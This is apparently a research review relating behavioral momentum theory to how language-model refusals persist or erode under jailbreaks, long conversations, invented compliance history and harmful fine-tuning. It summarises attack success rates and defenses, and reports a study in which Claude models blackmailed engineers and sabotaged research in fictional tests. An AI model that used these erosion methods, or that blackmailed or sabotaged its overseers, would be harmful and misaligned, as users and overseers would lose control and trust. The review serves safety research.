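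Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group silent when its answers are all refusals or all compliant. They give the frequency of silent groups as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the refusal rate and G is the number of answers in a group. With eight answers and a refusal rate of 99 percent, about 92 percent of groups are silent. All the learning comes from the other 8 percent, which contain at least one compliant answer. Averaged over all groups, the update is still seven-eighths of p(1 − p), which shrinks as the refusal rate approaches 100 percent. The silent groups are not an additional obstacle, because this average already includes them.

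These figures are for a version of GRPO that only subtracts the group's average reward. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes the average update in large groups proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). The average update then falls only fivefold as the refusal rate rises from 50 to 99 percent, and learning or undoing a 99 percent refusal rate takes about 20 units of time instead of 108. Learning and undoing it still take equally long, so the division changes the speed of learning without adding any memory of past reward.

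Silent groups are common, at least in mathematics. Bay and Yearick used one model's solve rates on about 216,000 problems to calculate that 44 percent of the problems would give a silent group of eight. *EP-GRPO* (2026) counted silent groups in a training run with groups of eight and found no variation in reward in about 59 percent of the training steps. The share rose from 54 percent early in training to 62 percent late.

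Latif, Dailey and colleagues may have met the same problem with refusals in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026). They used GRPO to make a small reasoning model safer, with 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, eight answers to each and a safety instruction in the system prompt. The model learned nothing, and they think this was because the instruction often led to eight clean refusals of the same harmful request, all with full reward. They did not report how often a prompt got the same reward for all eight answers, so this explanation remains untested. Even with 1,000 prompts, the share of unsafe responses without the instruction was 15.4 percent before training and 15.2 percent after, a difference well within the margin of error.

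Their preferred method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores each copy on a batch of prompts, and moves the weights toward the copies that scored best. This avoids comparing answers to the same prompt. With the original 30 prompts and a pull toward the starting weights, the method reduced unsafe responses to 9.9 percent. The two runs differed in several other ways, so the comparison does not establish that silent groups caused GRPO's poor result. It does suggest that silent groups occur in one family of algorithms, not in reward training generally.

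### Random reward still changes a model

Free reward cancels in the average update when steps are very small. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested what happens in real training by assigning the reward for each answer to a math problem by coin flip. The rewards carried no information about the answers, but the models still changed.

The direction depended on clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability. The answers of a 7-billion-weight model became steadily more predictable with clipping, but more varied without it. One model's accuracy on a math test rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps of unclipped training, but the run became unstable around step 150.

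Chen and colleagues also analyzed the case of two possible actions. Without clipping, random reward tends to make an action less likely once its probability exceeds 82.4 percent. By that calculation, a refusal rate of 90 percent would drift slightly downward under random reward, while clipping could push it up. Neither effect resembles behavioral mass, because the direction depends on clipping rather than on how much reward the context provides. The coin flips also don't fully match the pigeon experiments, because they replaced all useful reward, while the birds continued to earn grain by pecking.

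### Momentum compared with reward prediction error

A similar objection exists within psychology. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a hypothesis paper about teaching autistic children, claims that extra reward slows learning and compares momentum theory with the model behind that claim. In that model, delay, motivation and the learner's readiness to update each multiply the gap between actual and expected reward, so a severe problem with any one of them can nearly stop learning.

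When the response is averaged over occasions with and without a reward, the update becomes proportional to the probability of reward given the response minus the probability of reward without it. If rewards are all or nothing, this equals the reward difference in the toy model. Suppose 15 percent of refusals earn a reward and compliance earns none, a difference of 15 percentage points. If 45 percent of all answers then receive a free reward, and no answer can receive more than one reward, the probabilities become 53 percent for refusal and 45 percent for compliance. The difference falls to about 8 points, so the network learns refusal at little more than half the speed. Free reward leaves the difference unchanged only when it is added on top of whatever an answer has earned.

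The paper argues that the two accounts do not conflict because they concern different outcomes. It predicts that free or alternative reward will slow the learning of a response, as prediction error implies, and make the response more persistent once learned, as momentum theory implies. A test therefore has to measure both learning speed and persistence. If extra reward failed to slow learning when delay and reward value were held constant, that would be evidence against the prediction-error account. The paper also predicts that a distinct signal accompanying the free rewards would reduce the slowing, because the signal, rather than the context, would come to predict them.

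The paper presents no new data, and its prediction about persistence comes from momentum theory. Its own equations predict the opposite when applied to extinction. Each unrewarded response falls further short of expectation for a learner that expects a reward 60 percent of the time than for one that expects it 15 percent of the time. In this model, the shortfall counts against whichever response the learner has just made, so the most common response loses the most and should fade faster in the richer context. This matches Craig and Shahan's finding that rats stopped pressing sooner after frequent food, but not the results from pigeons whose rich and lean contexts alternated.

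A policy gradient does not share this feature. It changes t only slightly after a common answer and a lot after a rare one, so if every answer produces the same negative prediction error, the changes cancel on average. Whether extinction weakens a behavior can therefore depend on a small detail of the update rule, even among models that all learn from prediction errors.

### Does reward make agents stubborn?

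Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, asked whether reward training makes agents cling to familiar actions. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text puzzles, such as opening a locked chest. In most games, a key works 80 percent of the time. In a few, the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer opens the chest instead. A failed key looks the same in both cases, so after each failure the agent has to decide whether to try the key again or switch.

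The researchers wrote all the training games, so they could calculate the ideal belief at every point. They trained the models with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation or penalizing the models for changing too much, which is close to the method in the toy model. The key had earned most of the reward, so a stubborn agent would have become slower to give it up. The table shows how likely the models were to choose the hammer over the key.

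| Chance that the lock has changed, and failures so far | Ideal belief that it has changed | Hammer, before reward training | Hammer, after | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5%, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30%, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues report that reward training made the models more persistent where persisting increased their reward and less persistent where it did not. In other tests, the training closed 74 to 95 percent of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible strategy.

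This result follows from the reward-difference equation but not from a simple reading of momentum theory, though it is a weak test of the theory. The training included games in which the key failed, so the agents were rewarded for responding well to the disruptor itself, whereas momentum theory concerns disruptors that the learner has not been trained to handle. The study also did not compare contexts with different amounts of reward.

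The outcome changed when switching was rare in the original games. When the right switch made up at most 1 in 232 of the decisions after two failures, the agents did not learn it in any of 90 training runs. Training instead cut the already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The agents did become more stubborn here, because they almost never tried the action that would have earned more reward.

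The more groups in which the new action could be expected to win at least once, the more likely a run was to learn to switch. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch with about 10 such groups, a 50% chance with 35, and a 90% chance with 80. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before.

The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning that tries to remove a refusal. If a model complies 1 percent of the time, about 8 percent of groups of eight answers contain a compliant one, so it takes about 450 groups to get 35 that do. If the model complies 0.1 percent of the time, it takes about 4,400. The threshold of 35 is specific to these puzzles, and the models had at most 85 million weights, so the figures only indicate how steeply the difficulty rises. On this reasoning, persistence again depends on the refusal rate rather than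 the amount of reward in the context.

The study also has some evidence on experience without reward. During the original training, which was pure imitation, some rules appeared in 90,000 games and others in only 900. The models adjusted less with each failure on the rare rules than on the common ones, so more experience with a rule did not make them persist with it more. By contrast, the much larger OLMo-3-7B, which the researchers questioned without training it further, switched after one failure 95 percent of the time when its initial preference for the usual tool was weak, but 74 percent when the preference was strong. With a strong preference, it was also less likely to switch before any failure, so the difference may reflect where it started.

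### What one number leaves out

The objection depends on the assumption that a refusal can be described by one number. Laroche and Tachet des Combes state this assumption explicitly. Their proof requires any two sets of weights that produce the same behavior to respond identically to an update, and they note that their theorems "do not deal with overparametrization," which is normal in large networks.

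With just two weights, the refusal rate no longer determines how fast later training weakens the refusal. Suppose t is the product of weights a and b. Both a = b = 2.14 and a = 4.6 with b = 1 give t = 4.6 and a refusal rate of 99 percent. When later training adjusts both weights, t changes in proportion to a² + b², which is 9.2 in the first case and 22.2 in the second, so the unbalanced refusal begins to weaken about 2.4 times as fast. A large network can therefore store something like mass in its weights. But the example doesn't explain why more reward in a context should lead to the more durable arrangement, as momentum theory requires.

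Two models with equal refusal rates can also have different logits, because a refusal rate is an average over many requests. For example, one model might refuse each of 100 requests 90 percent of the time, while another refuses 90 of them 99.9 percent of the time and the other ten almost never. Both have an overall refusal rate of about 90 percent. If a jailbreak lowers every logit by 2.2, the rate falls to 50 percent in the first model but only to 89 percent in the second. This difference is consistent with the toy model, which applies to one request at a time, and matching refusal rates on each request would remove it.

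A common addition to training gives reward frequency a lasting role. Many trainers penalize a model for drifting from a reference model, usually the one they started with. In the toy model, the average change becomes:

learning rate × p(1 − p) × [reward difference − β(t − t₀)]

Here t₀ is the reference model's logit and β is the strength of the penalty. The logit now settles at t₀ + (reward difference)/β. With t₀ = 0 and β = 0.1, rewarding 60 percent of refusals gives a refusal rate of 99.8 percent, while rewarding 15 percent gives 82 percent. When the rewards stop, the penalty pulls both rates back toward the reference model's, so extinction now has an effect. But free reward still cancels out of the reward difference, and two contexts with the same refusal rate and the same reference logit still decline identically, so the penalty lets reward frequency affect persistence only through the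 refusal rate.

Some methods train a separate value network to estimate how much reward to expect, instead of averaging over a group. If the estimate depends only on the context, its errors cancel because it subtracts the same amount from every answer. Errors in an estimate for a half-written answer don't necessarily cancel. If answers that begin with a refusal have earned a lot of reward, the network may keep assigning a high value to that beginning for a while after the reward stops, and training would continue to favor it. This would give refusals some of the history-dependence that momentum theory describes, but starting later training with a new value network would erase it.

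Shared weights are a more serious challenge to the objection. The toy model gives each request its own logit, but in a real network an update for one request changes weights that many others use. In the puzzle study, agents tended to learn to switch to the new tool on all nine tested rules or on none. In one run, reward raised the agent's probability of switching on one rule by 93 percentage points, even though the agent never tried the new tool on that rule during training.

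If a network uses the same features to recognize a system prompt, solve arithmetic and refuse, rewarding arithmetic could also change its refusals. In the puzzle study, the rewarded skill itself spread, so that result does not indicate in which direction refusals would change.

### The prediction for the three contexts

In the proposed experiment, the lean and lean-plus-alternative contexts each have 15 rewarded refusals per 100 episodes, and the rich context has 60. At a refusal rate of 90 percent, the average update to the refusal logit is 0.015 times the learning rate in the first two contexts and 0.06 times the learning rate in the rich one. The arithmetic rewards add nothing to this update because they affect only the arithmetic tokens.

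On the strict version of this view, refusals in the rich context should become more frequent during training and therefore harder to disrupt. Once the researchers match refusal rates request by request, this advantage should disappear, and refusals in all three contexts should decline equally under any disruptor that acts equally on their logits. Refusals in the lean and lean-plus-alternative contexts should do so even without matching. If refusals decline less in the lean-plus-alternative context than in the lean one despite equal starting rates, a single logit per request is not enough to describe them.

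## The view that refusals fail where training did not reach

In behavioral momentum theory, a jailbreak or a long distraction acts as a force on a refusal, and the refusal's mass determines how much it weakens. The main explanation in machine learning, which involves no force, is that safety training teaches a model to refuse in the situations the training covers. An unusual input puts the model in a situation the training did not cover, so the model falls back on what it learned earlier from predicting ordinary text.

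A dog that begs at the dinner table but not at the garden gate stops begging immediately when it is carried to the gate. The habit is no weaker, though, and the begging returns as soon as the dog is back at the table. Momentum theory is instead about how well the begging would persist at the table if there were visitors or the dog was already full.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

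A model writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves later ones close to what the model would have written without the training. They called this shallow alignment.

With shallow alignment, two models could refuse equally often but differ in how well their refusals persist under attack. Suppose one model opens with a refusal 99 percent of the time, but switches to refusing only 5 percent of the time once it has begun to comply. Another opens with a refusal 98 percent of the time and switches half the time. Both refuse about 99 percent of harmful requests. Under an attack that prevents the opening refusal, the first model refuses 5 percent of the time and the second 50 percent, even if both received the same amount of reward.

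In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how far a safety-trained Llama model's token predictions on harmful requests differed from those of a base model, which has had only the first stage of training. The difference (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions match) fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 near the twentieth token. They attribute the decline to later tokens receiving a much weaker training signal than early ones. An early token influences everything after it, so it receives signal from the whole answer.

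Reinforcement learning may also contribute to this failure. If 99 percent of a model's answers during training open with a refusal, the model rarely has a chance to learn to switch to a refusal partway through a compliant answer. Rewarding refusals four times as often would not help much, because nearly all the extra reward would go to answers that opened with a refusal.

Part of the measured difference is unrelated to safety, because the two Llama models came from different releases and one had learned to chat as well as to refuse. The tokens that the base model preferred more strongly were mostly punctuation and formatting. But there were more of these tokens on harmful requests under attack than on harmless ones, even late in the answer (about 35 compared with 25), so style cannot explain the whole pattern.

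Bach and colleagues then intervened while a model wrote, penalizing the tokens that the base model preferred at each position. The success rate of one type of attack, which targets the opening of an answer, fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, and most scores on general tests changed by only a point or two. Building the same penalty into training gave more mixed results. Attack success fell from 23 to 0.5 percent on Llama-2-7B, from 90 to 15 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 96 to 16 percent on Qwen-3-8B, but only from 86 to 44 percent on Qwen-2.5-7B. The paper's introduction reports a reduction of 96–98 percent across model families, but only the Llama-2 result fits that range.

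### A refusal lost just before the answer

Before this extra training, Qwen-3-8B explicitly discussed safety in 145 of its 384 answers under attack, but 136 of those 145 were harmful. A model can evidently recognize that a request is harmful and still help with it.

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) traced this failure in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity at one token to estimate how likely the model is to refuse. In models with weak safety, this estimate rose as the model considered a harmful request, then stayed about as high as in safer models from the same families. It fell sharply over the last few tokens of the thinking, a fixed sequence that marks where the answer begins. Safer models showed little or no drop there. When the researchers cut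 the thinking short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

Much of the drop came from a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off 3 percent of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10 percent.

The repair required few training examples. Yin and colleagues measured how far the refusal score fell between the thinking and the answer on each of 40,000 safety examples, then trained only on the 700 with the largest falls (about 1.7 percent). On a benchmark of direct harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 32.0 to 5.0 percent for an 8-billion-weight model and from 31.2 to 3.0 percent for a 7-billion-weight one. Training on all 40,000 examples lowered these rates to 2.5 and 1.0 percent, so training on the 700 achieved more than 90 percent of the improvement. On a second benchmark, WildJailbreak,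 it achieved about 76 and 86 percent of the improvement.

This suggests that the models had already learned to recognize what they should refuse and only needed to connect that recognition to their answers. If their refusals had been weak throughout, a few hundred examples would probably not have been enough. However, the reported comparison doesn't include a random set of 700 examples, so almost any 700 might have worked just as well.

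Another problem is that the probe may have learned to detect harmful subjects instead of an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of other answers came from ordinary conversations. A high score during the thinking would then mean only that the model had recognized a harmful subject. The experiment with attention heads is better evidence, because it changed how often the models gave harmful answers.

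### Long and distracting inputs

The television in Mace's group home made both men sort less cutlery. Long stretches of irrelevant text have a less consistent effect on refusals. *When Refusals Fail* tested four models as agents and padded each task with up to 200,000 tokens. The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusal rate on harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
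|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then rose near the model's length limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

The range for Grok reflects a discrepancy in the paper. The abstract reports a fall to about 10 percent, but the results section reports a fall by half.

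If padding acted only as a force against refusals, it should have lowered refusal rates or left them unchanged. On the coverage view, the direction of the change depends on what each model does by default with inputs unlike its training data, so refusal rates could rise in one model and fall in another. The view therefore predicts very little until someone can say in advance which models will refuse more and which will refuse less.

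The refusal counts are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-nano also became worse at harmless tasks, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the additional refusals. A model may decline a task simply because it has lost track of it. In the two models where the researchers varied the position of the padding, it hurt performance less when it came before the task description than when it came after. The effect of the same amount of text therefore depended on how far it separated the instruction from the action.

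### Conversations that go on for a hundred turns

Long conversations have a more consistent effect. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, gave three open models a harmful request and had a second copy of the same model play a user who kept pursuing it. A separate classifier judged every answer. The researchers explored every branch of a tree with two alternatives at each turn for the shorter conversations, and sampled 2,500 conversations per model and request for the longer ones.

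| Model | Request | Safe at first answer | Safe at sixth answer | Safe at fifty-first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The shape of this decline does not fit the simplest version of momentum theory. In the theory's equation, equal amounts of disruption reduce a behavior by equal proportions. If every exchange added the same amount of disruption, a behavior that fell to 61 percent after five exchanges would fall to less than 1 percent after fifty, but Llama was still at 44 percent. A momentum theorist could answer that later exchanges disrupt less than early ones, since the theory does not specify how much disruption each exchange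 adds.

A curve that drops steeply and then flattens would also appear if each conversation tended to settle into either refusing or complying and stay there. One finding suggests this happens. As the conversations went on, the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages safe, but the model's answers kept getting worse. If answers depended only on the latest message, they should have improved. Salmani and Lewis think earlier concessions, which remain in the text the model reads, make further ones more likely. They also caution that the classifier can rate a message safe even when it indirectly serves the harmful aim.

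The study covered only two requests and included no harmless conversations of the same length for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of length from that of persistent pressure. Safety also declined in the much shorter conversations of *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, where the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 6.5 and then 5.5 over three turns.

A firm first refusal is only limited evidence that the rest of a conversation will be safe. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) found that conversations in which users clarified what they wanted ended at similar levels of harmfulness, however safe the first answer was. A regression in the same study did link safer first answers to safer conversations overall. Both momentum theory and the coverage view are consistent with a weak link, since neither treats the undisrupted refusal rate as a measure of persistence.

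### Easy requests before a hard one

One therapy places easy requests before a difficult one, using compliance with the easy requests to produce compliance with the difficult one. Mace and colleagues tried it in 1988 with adults in a group home. When a difficult request such as "clear the table" came soon after three easy ones, the adults were much more likely to comply or complied much faster. Behavioral momentum partly inspired the technique, so its success might seem to support the theory.

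Nevin was more cautious in 1996. The theory can explain the effect if rewards for the easy requests add mass to compliance, but he saw several difficulties. The technique is used in one setting, whereas the theory's best evidence comes from alternating ones. Three requests are too few to establish a stable baseline. The hard request is also a more demanding version of the behavior, unlike a disruptor such as feeding a pigeon before a session.

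Some results were also awkward for the theory. The benefit disappeared when the therapist waited 20 seconds instead of 5 before making the hard request, although the theory treats mass as durable. In other studies, amusing stories or pleasant comments improved compliance without any easy requests. Nevin suggested that these acted as free rewards and added mass to compliance, but this explanation works only if they added less mass to noncompliance. He concluded that the theory could make sense of the technique, that other explanations were possible, and that applying laboratory findings in the clinic takes "a certain amount of faith".

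The corresponding concern for a language model is that answering easy requests might make it less likely to refuse a harmful one. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) tested something close to this with 50 ambiguous cybersecurity requests and eight models. Before each request, the researchers placed invented replies in which the assistant had accepted or refused other requests. Models complied 75.3 percent of the time with no history, 81.0 percent after acceptances and 57.8 percent after refusals.

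Earlier compliance therefore seems to weaken later refusals, but only modestly, and earlier refusals strengthen them more. On a logit scale, the effect of refusals was more than twice that of acceptances. In a smaller test with 20 requests, compliance was 42 percent after refusals, 68 percent after acceptances of unrelated tasks and 77 percent after acceptances of related ones, so the subject mattered less than one might expect. All of these requests were ambiguous, and the effect on plainly harmful ones could be smaller. Some models also gave limited help, which is neither full compliance nor refusal.

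Reward cannot explain these differences, because the weights stayed fixed and the model had neither written the earlier replies nor received any reward for them. The model probably used those replies as evidence of how the assistant in this conversation behaves. *SafeMT* (2025) similarly suggests that models that handle both images and text continue a cooperative pattern from earlier replies when a harmful query arrives. Bouton's account of relapse in animals has the same structure, because the animal uses its surroundings to determine which earlier lesson applies. The clinical technique and its counterpart in language models thus produce similar behavior, but this similarity is not evidence of behavioral mass in either.

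### Why reasons carried further than examples

Coverage also matters between whole kinds of task. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in fictional tests. These tests measure misconduct by a model facing its own dilemma, not whether it refuses a user's harmful request, so they are relevant to refusals only by analogy.

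At the time, nearly all of Claude's harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools, while the tests had the model use tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this gap was largely responsible for the misbehavior. They hypothesized that when safety training covers too little, a model reverts to expectations learned from the text it was first trained on, which includes many stories about AIs that behave badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if part of its training applied only to the Claude character.

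Training on cases like the test reduced misconduct on the test but did not improve results on separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of misconduct. On the test, about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3 percent, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1 percent.

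In a different dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Although the model never had to make the choice itself, training on this dataset again reduced misconduct on the original test to about 1 percent, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. This model also had the best overall score on the audits. Another approach was to train a base model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

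Two training methods can therefore give nearly equal results on one test and unequal results on others. Momentum theory would explain the difference by how often reward was given, but the methods differed in what their examples taught. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward rate, although the researchers report similar effects from reinforcement learning with the same prompts.

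This result is also hard to explain by coverage in the ordinary sense. A small number of advice conversations worked as well as the other examples, even though they resembled the test less. The quality of the reasoning apparently mattered most. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, and without that step misconduct was 19 percent instead of 1 percent. Adding unneeded tools to ordinary safety training also helped by a small but significant amount, which is closer to what simple coverage would predict.

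Safety training may not usually generalize as well as it did with the advice data. Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Explaining failed refusals by gaps in training coverage requires a way to measure coverage before the model fails. If the only evidence of a gap is the failure itself, the explanation is circular, just as it is circular to explain persistence by mass without tying mass to reward. Similarity to the training examples is the natural measure, but it would have ranked Anthropic's datasets in the wrong order.

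### How a momentum theorist could reply

A momentum theorist can accept that coverage matters and argue that reward history also matters. The animal and human experiments give some support for this, because they compared contexts with about equal coverage. Sorting red cutlery had prepared the men in the group home for the television no better than sorting green cutlery had. They still persisted more with the color that had earned them more popcorn or coffee, so unequal coverage cannot explain the difference.

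The two explanations could fit into one equation, in which coverage affects a disruptor's force and reward history determines the mass. Suppose an unfamiliar disruptor lowers refusals from 90 to 60 percent in a lean context and to 70 percent in one with four times the reward. A more familiar disruptor with half the force, perhaps made familiar by training with distractors, would lower refusals to 73 percent in the lean context and 79 percent in the richer one. If only coverage mattered, refusals would fall to the same rate in both contexts, 60 percent with the unfamiliar disruptor and 73 percent with the familiar one.

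This reply limits the theory to disruptors that leave the training context recognizable. Pigeons kept seeing the red or green light while the experimenter disrupted their pecking, so the context that had built the mass was still present. Some inputs may hide or replace the signals that a model learned to respond to, and the theory then makes no prediction, however much reward the refusals earned. Many successful jailbreaks may be of this kind.

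### What equal coverage implies for the three contexts

The proposed experiment holds coverage nearly constant, because its three contexts differ only in their rewards and in one color word. If the coverage view is right, refusals that start at equal rates should decline about equally in all three contexts under any given disruptor. The same should happen if a single logit per request determines persistence.

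On the coverage view, unlike the single-logit account, disruptors should differ greatly in how much they reduce refusals, with the largest reductions on the inputs least like the training data. To test this, researchers would have to rank the disruptors by similarity to the training data before seeing any results. A short harmless exchange before the request could be one of the mildest disruptors. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* includes such a condition, in which the model first answers a factual question on the same topic.

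In a short training run, rewarded refusals would cover more of the harmful requests in the rich context than in the lean one, because the rich context has four times as many of them. Refusals in the rich context might then generalize and persist better even if behavioral mass played no part. The researchers can reduce this risk by training until the model has been rewarded several times for refusing every request in every context.

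The comparison between lean and lean plus alternative avoids the problem, because the model earns the same number of rewards for refusing in both. If refusals hold up better where the model also earns rewards for correct arithmetic, coverage is an unlikely explanation, since arithmetic gives it no further practice at refusing.

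## How later training wears refusals away

Further training resembles extinction more closely than other disruptors of refusals do, because it can weaken a refusal permanently and for every user. Momentum theory predicts that refusals will survive further training better if earlier training rewarded them more frequently in their context. A simpler idea is that refusals will survive better the more total safety training the model has had, regardless of how frequent the rewards were.

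Strict extinction would reward neither refusal nor compliance. Researchers have instead mostly trained models to give harmful answers, which is closer to rewarding the opposite behavior, or trained them on something harmless, such as mathematics, and checked whether their refusals weakened as a side effect.

### A learner that counts

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), researchers in law and finance, make the clearest argument that the total matters. Their paper, *Alignment by Socialization*, models an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, as when a user asks an assistant to share a confidential document. Each time a situation comes up, the environment rewards one of the two actions. The agent counts how often the situation has come up and how often the environment rewarded the task there, and it completes the task in roughly that proportion. Two constants,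 a and b, serve as imaginary earlier observations in favor of the task and the rule, respectively, so the agent can act before it has any experience.

Suppose people never reward sharing the document, and the agent meets this situation n_H times among them. Someone then trains it in a sandbox, an artificial environment that rewards only finished tasks, where the situation comes up n more times. The probability that the agent now breaks the rule is:

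(a + n)/(a + b + n_H + n)

With a and b both at 1 and a depth n_H of 100, the agent breaks the rule 1 percent of the time when it enters the sandbox, 10 percent after 10 sandbox exposures and 50 percent after 100. In general, the probability reaches one half after n = n_H + b − a exposures, which equals n_H when a and b are equal. Each sandbox exposure cancels one earlier exposure, so reversing the agent's usual choice takes about as many exposures as teaching it did.

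The first violation comes much sooner than reversal. Early in the sandbox, the probability of a violation on the nth exposure is roughly n/n_H, and these probabilities add up to about n²/(2n_H) over the first n exposures. The probability of no violation in n exposures is then about e^(−n²/(2n_H)), which falls to one half at n = √(2n_H ln 2). A hundredfold increase in depth therefore delays reversal a hundredfold but the first violation only about tenfold.

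| Memory | Depth of earlier training (n_H) | Exposures until reversal | Exposures until a violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every count | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Keeps every count | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Keeps every count | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgets at a rate of 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgets at a rate of 0.1 | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

These figures assume that an evaluator checks one decision per exposure. When many copies of the agent run at once, the wait for the first violation is divided by the square root of the number of copies. At a depth of 10,000, one copy would probably commit a violation within about 118 exposures, and at least one of a hundred copies would probably do so within about 12.

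The last two rows describe an agent that keeps no counts. After each exposure, it moves its probability of breaking the rule a tenth of the way toward whatever the environment just rewarded. Even if that probability is zero when the agent enters the sandbox, it rises to 1 − 0.9^n after n exposures, so no amount of earlier training can keep it below one half past the seventh exposure.

The counting agent has something like behavioral mass, but it comes from the number of exposures. Suppose people rewarded the rule 9 times out of 10 in one situation and 90 times out of 100 in another. Ignoring the constants, the agent breaks the rule 10 percent of the time in both, but reversal takes 8 sandbox exposures in the first situation and 80 in the second. So training for ten times as long at the same reward rate makes the agent ten times as resistant, whereas in momentum theory it should make no difference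 once behavior is stable. Rewards for other behavior in the same setting don't add to the agent's resistance, because it counts each situation separately. The square root in the formula for the first violation matches the exponent of 0.5 in some momentum research only by coincidence, because it applies to a count of exposures.

The model rewards one action or the other at every exposure, so it also does not cover extinction or a schedule under which most refusals earn nothing, both of which momentum theory addresses.

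### Networks with and without their old data

Brennan and colleagues then tested small neural networks, with two layers of 32 units, in a world of 144 situations. In 60 of these situations, people never rewarded the task. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Each update used the network's whole history with full replay, but only the latest observation without replay.

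The table shows how long the networks' good conduct lasted in the sandbox, averaged over those 60 situations.

| Earlier exposures per situation | Reversal, by the formula | Reversal, with replay | Reversal, without replay | First violation, by the formula | First violation, with replay | First violation, without replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 15 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 139 | 139 | 129 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 2 |
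| 1,389 | 1,389 | 1,197 | 1 | 44 | 48 | 2 |

With replay, the networks followed the counting formula closely. Without it, a hundred times as much earlier training bought no extra protection at all.

The success with replay is easy to over-read, because the network's persistence may come more from the stored data than from any lasting change in its weights. After 139 exposures among people and 21 in the sandbox, the network still draws about 87 percent of its training examples for that situation from the earlier period, whereas a pigeon in extinction gets no further training on earlier examples.

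Networks trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, differed even more. After about 139 exposures among people, those with full replay followed the rule throughout the sandbox phase. Those without replay broke it every time after 10 exposures.

Brennan and colleagues propose a similar test on an open language model, using tasks that pair a goal with a rule. They would vary the length of human feedback and of task-only training, run them in both orders, and compare supervised with reinforcement learning, each with and without replay. They would record when the model's usual choice reverses and when the model first breaks the rule. They would also check whether a penalty for drifting from the well-behaved model slows the reversal. This would be a good test of whether total training matters, but testing momentum theory would also require groups with the same total training and different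 reward rates.

### More safety training and faster loss

Results from language models have so far been less encouraging. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The curves crossed, as they had for Nevin's pigeons, but here more training made the behavior less persistent.

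Ji and colleagues call this rebound and compare a language model to springs joined end to end:

F ∝ |D| × ΔD_KL

F is the force of the later training, |D| is the size of an earlier dataset, and ΔD_KL is the change in how far the model's predictions are from that dataset. The same force produces a larger change for a smaller dataset. Pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training, so later training should disturb safety far more than it disturbs general language ability.

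That may explain why refusals are fragile, but it does not easily explain the experiment. A larger safety dataset should act as a stiffer spring, so the models with 10,000 safe examples should have changed less than those with 1,000. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast initial loss to the model's distance from its pretrained behavior, just as a spring pulls back harder the further it is stretched. These two effects oppose each other, and the equation alone does not show which is larger.

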